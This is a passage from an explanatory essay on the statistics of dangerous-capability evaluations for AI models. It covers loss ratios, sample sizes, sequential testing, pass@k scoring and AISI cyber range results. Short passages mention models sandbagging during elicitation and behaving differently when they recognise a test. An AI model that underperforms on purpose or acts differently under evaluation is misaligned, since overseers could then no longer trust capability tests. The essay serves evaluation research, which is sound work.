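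The earlier signal detection example (averages of 40 and 60, standard deviation 10) shows what a 5% false alarm rate would imply about costs. If the prior probability of a crossing is 10%, the best cut-off score depends on the loss ratio as follows:

| Loss ratio | Best cut-off score | False alarm rate | Missed crossings, as a share of models truly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 17% | 15% |
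| 100 | 38 | 58% | 1% |

The conventional 5% false alarm rate implies a judgment about the costs of error, even when nobody states it. It puts the cut-off at 56.4 and misses 36% of the models above the threshold. This would be the best choice only if a missed crossing were about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the prior were 50%, it would be the best choice only if a *false alarm* were about 3.6 times as bad as a missed crossing, which few people would accept for biological weapons.

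A 5% false alarm rate is also different from acting when the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. The second rule corresponds to a loss ratio of 19, meaning that a missed crossing is treated as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the same calculation for an untreated disease.

### What the errors cost, and who pays

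| Error | Cost | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Delayed release, and money spent on unnecessary safeguards | The developer and its customers |
| False alarm | Refused requests for legitimate research, such as work on vaccines | Scientists, and patients who would have benefited |
| False alarm | Lost credibility, so that people take the next warning less seriously | Evaluators at first, and later the public |
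| Missed crossing | Exposure to severe harm without the promised safeguards | The public, most of whom had no say in the decision |

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the probability that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. They expect the least harm if only vetted users have access, more if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and the most if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same probability that a model has crossed the threshold might therefore be acceptable for a restricted release but not for an open one.

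Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million whether or not the model is dangerous, and would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack if the model is above the threshold. The legal definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York starts at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. For a model above the threshold, the safeguard would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The developer should therefore apply it if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%, which is the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. If the safeguard would instead remove a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion pandemic, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. The figures are invented, but they show how strongly the cut-off depends on the worst outcomes, about which there is the least evidence.

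Safeguards also vary in strength, and each can have its own cut-off. A filter that costs $100,000 and would prevent $10 million of expected harm is worthwhile once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1%. A security programme that costs $10 million and would prevent a further $50 million of harm is worthwhile only above 20%. At a probability of 5%, the developer should install the filter but not the security programme. Access can also be graded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes reusing developers' capability thresholds to decide which abilities each tier of users may have.

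Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 partly fits this pattern, since the company added biology filters to the public version without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2. A single verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" matters most when one threshold triggers many expensive measures at once.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

The costs of error should also influence where a developer sets the capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from a risk threshold, a direct limit on risk like those used in aviation. The developer then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm. Finally, the developer sets the capability threshold at the capabilities that would push the risk over the limit without added safeguards.

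A risk threshold also limits how uncertain a developer can be about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. If a model above the capability threshold would create a one-in-10,000 annual chance without safeguards, and a model below it would create almost none, the developer can tolerate at most a 1% probability that the model has crossed. A loss ratio of about 100 gives the same cut-off, but deriving it from the risk threshold doesn't require assigning a value to a death or a delay.

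Other industries have had to set such limits, and the limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also disproportionately strict about large accidents. For example, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit becomes 100 times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

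Another way to grade safeguards is to set two limits on risk, as many industries do. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, while risk between the two is acceptable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers base decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. This seems sensible, but uncertainty about risk still affects where the thresholds are set. If the risk model is badly wrong, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, and even a perfect test of whether an AI model has crossed it would lead to bad decisions.

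### Disputes over priors and costs

Many people doubt that anyone can supply the numbers this rule needs. Even in medicine, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, describes the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm as usually unknown and impossible to measure. These numbers are even harder to estimate for AI. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A developer that used the FBI figure instead could get a loss ratio about 30 times lower. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold.

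However, a rough range for the loss ratio is often enough to make the decision. After the negative result in the screening example, anyone who puts the ratio above about 40 should apply the safeguards, so people whose estimates are 50 and 5,000 can agree on what to do. If their estimates were 10 and 100, they would disagree, and they would learn more from arguing about costs than from repeating the test. Developers could help by publishing the loss ratio at which their verdict would change.

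Disagreement about the prior is sometimes harmless for the same reason. At a loss ratio of 10, two evaluators with priors of 2% and 30% should both apply safeguards after a positive result and hold off after a negative one. If a developer publishes the likelihood ratio of its result, readers can use their own priors. Kaur's proposed template for reporting test results includes this ratio, the loss ratio and the prior odds.

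Another reply is to avoid priors by using a minimax rule, which makes the worst expected loss as small as possible whether or not the model has crossed. In the signal detection example with a loss ratio of 10, this puts the cut-off score at 42.5, which gives false alarms for 40% of models below the threshold and misses 4% of models above it. The rule still needs a loss ratio, and someone who put the prior probability of a crossing at 31% would have chosen the same cut-off. Neyman (1977) quotes the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who called both the minimax rule and fixed levels such as 5% "quite untenable". That seems too harsh if a developer compares the minimax cut-off with several others, but the minimax rule is a poor way to settle an argument about how likely a crossing is.

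A missed crossing that leads to catastrophe might be a million times worse than a false alarm. The developer should then act on a one-in-a-million chance of a crossing, which no realistic test could rule out, so it would apply the safeguard whatever the tests showed. That may be right for a safeguard that imposes little burden, as it arguably is for the filters that Anthropic already puts on all its recent frontier models. If the safeguard is burdensome, the developer should double-check a loss ratio that high, because it may include harm that the safeguard wouldn't prevent. False alarms can also increase risk, for instance by delaying research on defences or by sending customers to a less careful company. If the ratio is still that high after accounting for these effects, the developer should admit that its tests cannot clear the model.

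I think the most worrying objection is that the developer chooses its own loss ratio. It bears most of the loss from a delay but only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the true ratio for society is 100, but a developer counts only a tenth of the public's losses and uses 10. After the negative result in the screening example, it would release the model without stronger safeguards even if it read the evidence correctly, although society would be better off with them.

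Publishing *L* before testing would make it harder to adjust the ratio to suit the result. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for setting risk thresholds in advance, but warn that a company that can no longer move the threshold has a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person controls the total.

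They also argue that regulators should ideally define the acceptable level of risk, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every developer must meet and may exceed, since a company that sets weak thresholds pressures its competitors to do the same. An outside body would have no better data on catastrophic costs than developers do, and it could be too cautious because it gets little credit for useful products that arrive on time. But it could at least take into account losses to people outside the company.

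## How much testing a "not crossed" verdict needs

The loss ratio determines how unlikely a crossing must be before a developer should treat a model as below a threshold. To show that a crossing is that unlikely, developers often cite tests in which the model never succeeded. Such a result can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending mainly on how many attempts the evaluators ran and what success rate they need to rule out.

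### What zero successes rule out

If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 20% success rate would fail 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time, so evaluators who see 20 straight failures can be fairly sure that the rate is lower than that. A model with a 5% success rate would do so 36% of the time, so they can't exclude 5%. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

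> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A shortcut called the rule of three is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. Kaur credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Evaluators can also start from the success rate they want to exclude. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a rule under which they can declare the rate to be below a small value ε after *n* straight failures if (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most 5%. Excluding a 10% rate takes 29 straight failures and excluding 1% takes 299, but no number of failures proves that the rate is zero.

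Requiring zero successes keeps missed crossings rare but can cause many false alarms. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and the model's true rate is 0.5%. The model would have no successes in 299 attempts only 22% of the time, so the test would fail to clear it about 78% of the time. Evaluators could instead run 2,000 attempts and allow up to 12 successes. They would then wrongly clear a model at the threshold about 4% of the time and correctly clear the 0.5% model about 79% of the time.

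### Kaur's sample sizes

An upper bound does not say how probable it is that a model has crossed the threshold, which is what the decision rule needs. Kaur calculates a likelihood ratio instead, by comparing two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers. Under one, it does so at a worrying rate *p*. Under the other, it does so at half that rate, because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

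> [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds fall by only 23%. When harm is that rare, a clean result is likely under both hypotheses, so it does little to distinguish them.

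With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the decision rule requires a likelihood ratio of at most 0.01. With a loss ratio of 10, it requires 0.1. Kaur calculates the number of clean trials this takes:

| Worrying rate | Clean trials needed, loss ratio 10 | Clean trials needed, loss ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

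The prior matters too. If the probability of the worse hypothesis started at 10% instead of 50%, the 915 trials would fall to 478.

Kaur assumes that evaluators could run at most 100,000 independent trials. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, they could then clear a model only if the worrying rate were above roughly 1 in 11,000. If the rate were below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of the worse hypothesis. Kaur argues that if a biological or chemical danger is that rare, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular danger is.

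In this scheme, a single harmful answer can favour either the higher or the lower of the two harm rates being compared. On 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so seeing just one favours the lower rate. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing one would favour the higher. In either case, a harmful answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it, and no number of clean trials could disprove that.

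Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, but the results assume independent trials, a fixed scoring rule and the halved rate. A model at that halved rate, the acceptable 0.5%, would complete 915 trials without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time. The table therefore shows how strong the evidence from a clean result would be, but a developer with such a model would rarely get one. If the alternative were a model that never gave a harmful answer, 459 clean trials would be enough.

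The scoring rule defines what counts as an event. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will find a higher rate, so the test needs fewer trials. Evaluators could similarly score the intermediate steps of a long task, but they would then have to show how success on those steps relates to the danger the threshold describes.

### From harmful answers to successful attempts

Harm rates can be very low because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but even low rates can matter because a model may answer millions of people. Capability tests try to remove the refusals, and the success rates that matter in them are usually higher. Suppose a model that completes a task on 20% of attempts has crossed the threshold, while 10% would be acceptable. At a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, 40 attempts with no successes are enough for a "not crossed" verdict. If the rates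 are 10% and 5% instead, the verdict needs 86 such attempts.

Each attempt costs more, however. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) notes that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. An evaluator who could easily send a model 10,000 short questions may only be able to afford 50 attempts at such a task.

Deciding which success rate would count as a crossing is also harder. CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, does not specify one. One success in 100 attempts may be enough for someone who can recognise a success and easily try again, but of little use to someone with materials for a single attempt. A developer that reports no success in 20 attempts has ruled out only success rates above about 14%, so it should explain why a lower rate would be acceptable.

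Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative findings at the success rates the accompanying policy claims implied. Their abstract, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, is listed by the machine-learning conference ICML.

### Attempts that resemble each other

Suppose a model tries each of 20 tasks 25 times and fails all 500 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 0.6%. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so later attempts at a task add less information than the first.

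Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how similar results within a task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 attempts per task and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing the 500 attempts by 3.4 gives an effective sample of about 147, and zero successes in 147 attempts gives an upper bound of 2.0%.

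This correction is rough, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the clustering instead. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives an upper bound of about 1.2% in this example, so clustering does raise the bound, but by less than the rough correction suggests. If *ρ* were 1, the 500 attempts would provide no more information than 20, and the bound would again be 14%.

Evaluators cannot estimate *ρ* from a test in which every attempt failed, because the results don't vary. They have to estimate it from models that sometimes succeed, or choose a cautious value. Running more tasks once each is usually better than repeating a few, though writing new tasks takes more work than rerunning old ones.

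Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. In 2023 Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such *prompts*. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the share of harmful *responses* because Anthropic did not report how many there were. Across nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful events and trials, and none with information about clustering.

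### When to stop testing

Fixing the number of attempts in advance can waste money. If a model succeeds on eight of its first ten attempts, the evaluators hardly need another 90 to conclude that its success rate is above 20%. Abraham Wald solved this problem for factory inspection in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. Inspectors update a likelihood ratio after every trial and stop as soon as it favors one hypothesis strongly enough.

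The test compares two fixed success rates. Suppose a model with a 20% rate has crossed the threshold, a model with a 5% rate is safely below it, and the evaluators accept about a 5% chance of error in either direction. They start with a ratio of 1 and multiply it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, after each failure, and by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, after each success. They clear the model if the ratio reaches 19 and declare a crossing if it falls to 1/19. Eighteen straight failures are enough to clear the model, and each success adds about eight to the number of failures needed.

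A fixed test with the same error limits needs 50 attempts. By Wald's approximation, a sequential test needs an average of about 28 for a model whose true success rate is 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim an average saving of up to 40% for capabilities that are truly absent. The saving depends on the two rates and the permitted errors. A model whose true rate is between the two rates can require many more attempts.

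Evaluators who stop early but use a calculation designed for a fixed sample will reach wrong "not crossed" verdicts more often than the calculation implies. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10%, exactly at the threshold, and the evaluators recalculate the ordinary 95% upper bound after every attempt, stopping as soon as it falls below 10%. They would stop after 29 attempts with no successes, 46 with one, 61 with two, 76 with three or 89 with four. At any one of these points, the chance of a wrong "not crossed" verdict is below 5%. But the chance that they stop at one of them by attempt 89 is about 11%, and it keeps rising if they continue testing.

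Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data come in is almost certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. An evaluator can do this without intending to cheat, because they may be more inclined to collect more data after a disappointing result than after a reassuring one, especially when a release is waiting.

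Anytime-valid methods allow evaluators to check the results as often as they like. In effect, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model is above the threshold, at odds that would make no profit on average if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Evaluators can therefore clear the model when they reach 20 units, whatever their reason for stopping. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this approach to evaluate language models and get reliable intervals from fewer labelled answers.

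Wald's likelihood ratio is the simplest bet of this kind. In the example with a 10% threshold, evaluators who bet on a true success rate of 2% would need 36 straight failures to clear the model instead of 29, a modest increase that lets them check the results at any time. Evaluators who want an estimate can use confidence sequences, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) recommends for continuous monitoring. These are intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value throughout the test.

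Bayesians reply that peeking does no harm. As Pilditch explains, a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. A developer that uses the loss-ratio rule can accept this argument if its prior and statistical model are reasonable. An outsider who doubts the prior will still want to know how often the procedure clears models that have crossed the threshold, and anytime-valid methods limit that error rate without a prior.

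A method from Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, stops a test when the Bayesian interval around the score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each, this would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the score by less than one percentage point on average. The method suits evaluators who want to measure performance, but a narrow interval can still include the threshold. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time.

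Ending a test once the interval is narrow enough is riskiest when the model rarely succeeds. After a run of failures, the interval around zero narrows quickly, even though the model might succeed if testing continued. When the measured success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

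### What more trials cannot repair

A large random sample of tasks can show how well a model performs on average at that kind of task, but it can't show that the model fails at every one. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that testers who see only a model's answers cannot in general certify such worst-case claims, because all the exceptions may be in cases they never tried. The proof concerns idealised classes of computer program, and real models may be more regular. But a developer that tests a model on ten pathogens still needs a reason to think the results would hold for an eleventh.

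Testers often look for exceptions deliberately, choosing each new case based on the last result. Zhou and colleagues show that this can be efficient, sometimes reaching a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. They study a search for inputs on which a system performs too badly. Whether testers are looking for such inputs or for tasks that a model performs too well, finding one proves that it exists, but finding none counts as clearance only if the testers would have found one had it been there.

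Weak elicitation is a more serious problem because it can affect every attempt at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, if the model has crossed the threshold, the evaluators' methods would never draw out the capability. A model that has crossed then has at least a 5% chance of producing a clean result, so the likelihood ratio of that result can't fall below 0.05, however many attempts the evaluators make. If the odds of a crossing were even before testing, a clean result could never lower its probability below about 4.8%.

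That is low enough to clear the model at a loss ratio of 10, where the cut-off is 9%. At a loss ratio of 100 the cut-off is 1%, and more testing with the same methods could not clear the model. The developer would first have to reduce the chance of a complete elicitation failure to 1% or less. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound on capability, and the practical difficulty is that nobody knows how likely such a failure is.

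Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two reasons besides deliberate sandbagging why a model might underperform. The model might remain reluctant to help with harm even after training meant to remove its refusals, or it might imitate how a person would approach the task when another method would work better.

Evaluators can respond by training the model on similar tasks and rewarding better performance. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the graders can recognise better work. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training, a model that underperforms on only one of the other five could still mislead them. Redwood Research accepts that some underperformance may remain, provided the developer leaves a safety margin for it.

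Evaluators can measure part of the shortfall with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. They run their usual procedure on it and count how often they detect the capability. If they rarely do, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. They also need the procedure's false alarm rate, because Kaur's likelihood ratio depends on both rates.

In Kaur's invented example, expert testers succeed in 90% of campaigns against models above the threshold and 10% of campaigns against models below it. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the testers instead succeeded in 85% of campaigns against models below the threshold, five failed campaigns together would give a ratio of only 0.13. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it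 contains, because the testers choose each prompt after seeing the answer to the previous one.

According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them. This omission seems easy to fix. A reference model is less useful if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the detection rate measured on the reference model will then be too high for the new one. For a capability that no existing model is known to have, evaluators can only use a stand-in and argue that it is similar enough. Evaluators also need to test any reference model many times. Detecting the capability in 10 runs out of 10 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%, by the same formula that gives the upper bound for a clean result.

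## Judging repeated attempts by the same model

When a model fails every attempt, evaluators only need to work out which success rates the failures rule out. Mixed results are harder to interpret. A model that solves a task on 3 of 10 attempts can clearly do it, but the danger depends on how many attempts an attacker would get. The result is also compatible with a true success rate of 10% or 60%.

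### Why results differ between runs

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer every time. In practice its answers still vary, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together.

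*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on 500 software-repair tasks. It tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run failed and the second solved the task.

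Temperature 0 also cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chose that setting to get repeatable results would still get noisy ones and would underestimate the model's capability.

A test with 500 tasks averages out much of this noise. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, but it would be about 7.5 points on a test with 20 similar tasks. Scores on single tasks vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

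Some runs fail because a tool crashes or a website responds too slowly. If a model succeeds on 3 of 10 runs and the evaluators later exclude two of the failures because of broken software, its success rate rises to 3 out of 8. That correction may be right, but evaluators should decide in advance which faults invalidate a run. Otherwise they may look for faults only in the runs that surprised them.

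Scores also depend on the prompt and scaffold that evaluators choose, and repeating a test with the same ones won't show their effect. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several ways. The average score across wordings estimates a typical user's success rate, but a determined attacker would keep whichever wording worked best. The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so evaluators can estimate the attacker's success rate by picking the best wording and testing it on fresh runs.

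### Adding tasks or adding runs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a score into variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and variance between runs of the same task. Averaging over more runs reduces only the second part. If every task gets the same number of runs, then

> variance of the average score = (variance between tasks ÷ number of tasks) + (variance between runs ÷ total attempts)

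Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% of the time on the other half. The variance between tasks is 0.04 and the variance between runs averages 0.17. The standard error (the typical error in the average score) then depends on the design:

| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 500 | 3.4 points |
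| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 2.8 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.0 points |

A formula from survey sampling weighs the extra precision from new tasks against the cost of writing them:

> best number of runs per task = √[(variance between runs ÷ variance between tasks) × (cost of writing a task ÷ cost of one run)]

If writing a task costs 25 times as much as running it once, the best design in this example has about ten runs per task. Evaluators can estimate the two variances from a small pilot.

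Repeats are more valuable when evaluators care about the specific tasks in the test, such as a fixed list of steps an attacker would have to complete, because the variance between tasks is then no longer a source of error. Repeats also help when evaluators compare two models on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty affect both models and partly cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that variation between runs is usually the larger source of noise in such comparisons.

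Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes about nine runs of each system, and that a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures account only for noise between runs on those 500 tasks. A different system could be better on another 500.

### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Mean success is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@*k* ("pass at *k*") is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Success in all *k* is the probability that every one of them does. If a model has succeeded on *c* of *m* attempts at a task, the standard estimates are

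> pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)
>
> success in all *k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 21 of these contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed 30% rate into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ gives 83%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimates above are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, but they work only if *k* is no larger than the number of attempts made.

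Evaluators average these estimates over all the tasks in a test. The results below come from Bjarnason and colleagues' runs of one model, DeepSWE-preview, with one scaffold:

| Score | Result | Actor it describes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 52.9% | Can retry cheaply and can tell when an attempt has worked |
| Mean success | 34.4% | Gets a single try |
| Success in all five | 15.5% | Cannot recognise success and has to trust whatever answer comes back |

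Retrying helps someone who can see at once whether an attempt worked, such as a person attacking a copy of a computer system, but someone who can't recognise success gains little because they have five answers and no way to choose. If they pick one at random, their chance of success is the model's mean success rate. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. The rate of success in all *k* attempts estimates how often they could safely use any answer the model gave. It also suits plans in which the same step has to work several times in a row.

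The gap between these scores can be large even with few runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one model three times on 107 planning and scheduling problems. The model solved 47 of them at least once, but only 14 every time.

### What a 5% average can mean

Kaur's calculations assumed a single rate of harmful answers, but success rates usually differ between tasks. The same 5% average can then imply very different results over many attempts:

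| Success rates behind the 5% average | Tasks solved at least once in 10 attempts | Tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts | Tasks solved twice in two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% rate | 40% | 92% | 0.25% |
| Most tasks are below 5%, a few far above | 31% | 60% | 0.7% |
| A tenth of tasks have a 50% rate, the rest 0% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |

The middle row assumes a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.5 and 9.5. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that using the average rate for every task can overstate pass@*k* when the tasks' true rates differ.

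A patient attacker who needs to solve many different tasks would prefer the model in the first row, while one who needs a quick, repeatable success on any one of them would prefer the model in the last row.

A test that runs each task once can't distinguish these models, because each would solve about 5 tasks in 100. With five runs per task, the first model would solve about 23 of the 100 tasks at least once, and the last model would solve about 10. Some repetition is therefore useful even if new tasks would give a more precise average.

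### Three successes in ten on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

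The exact 95% intervals for the success rate are about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. They overlap widely, but overlap alone does not show that the rates are equal. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, compares the rates directly. If the two checkpoints had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time.

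The ten runs of each checkpoint therefore do not establish that the newer one is better at the task. They also give little reason to think it isn't, because a comparison this small would detect a true rise from 30% to 60% only about 12% of the time. Detecting a rise that large 80% of the time would take between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests an improvement because the earlier one had not completed it.

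One valid completion proves that a model can carry out the whole attack in that environment. The first checkpoint had therefore crossed any threshold that requires only a single success. It is unclear whether either checkpoint would meet a threshold of succeeding half the time, because both intervals include 50%.

An attacker using the first checkpoint would have an estimated 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But the interval for the single-attempt success rate is so wide that the five-attempt chance could be anywhere from 29% to more than 99%. Retrying may also be harder against a real target. AISI's network has no active defenders, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, whereas a failed attack on a real company might alert its staff. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it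 would succeed against well-defended ones.

Counting only completions also discards information about partial progress. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten runs, which still allows a success rate of up to 26%. Evaluators who counted only completions would have seen no difference between Opus 4.6 and far weaker models. But the steps vary in difficulty, so completing 22 of 32 does not mean a model is two-thirds of the way to a successful attack.

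### Forecasting rare successes from few attempts

A developer may need to know how likely a model is to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts at a task when the developer can run only ten. Researchers can't compute the unbiased estimate of pass@*k* for more attempts than they ran, so they have to extrapolate.

A common method fits a straight line to pass@*k* on logarithmic scales. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that the points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The method can also predict success rates above 100%. The researchers instead fit a beta distribution to the tasks' success rates and calculate pass@*k* from it.

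The forecast depends mostly on the hardest tasks, because over many attempts a model will almost certainly solve a task whether its success rate is 25% or 75%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if success rates follow a beta distribution, its first parameter determines how quickly the remaining failures disappear as attempts increase. In the middle row of the earlier table that parameter is 0.5, so quadrupling a large number of attempts roughly halves the share of unsolved tasks. Kazdan and colleagues therefore direct each new attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far, rather than using attempts to measure easy tasks precisely.

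They tested the method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, comparing its forecasts with the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods. But the tests covered at most 10,000 attempts, and developers with hundreds of millions of users may need to forecast for far more.

The method also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same chance of success, so an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the forecast. A beta distribution overestimates success on tasks that the model can never solve, because it gives every task some chance of success. In the last row of the table, the true share of solved tasks stays at 10%, but a fitted beta distribution would predict further gains. Such forecasts seem to be most useful for deciding where to test next and to be weak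 grounds for clearing a model.

### Hierarchical models

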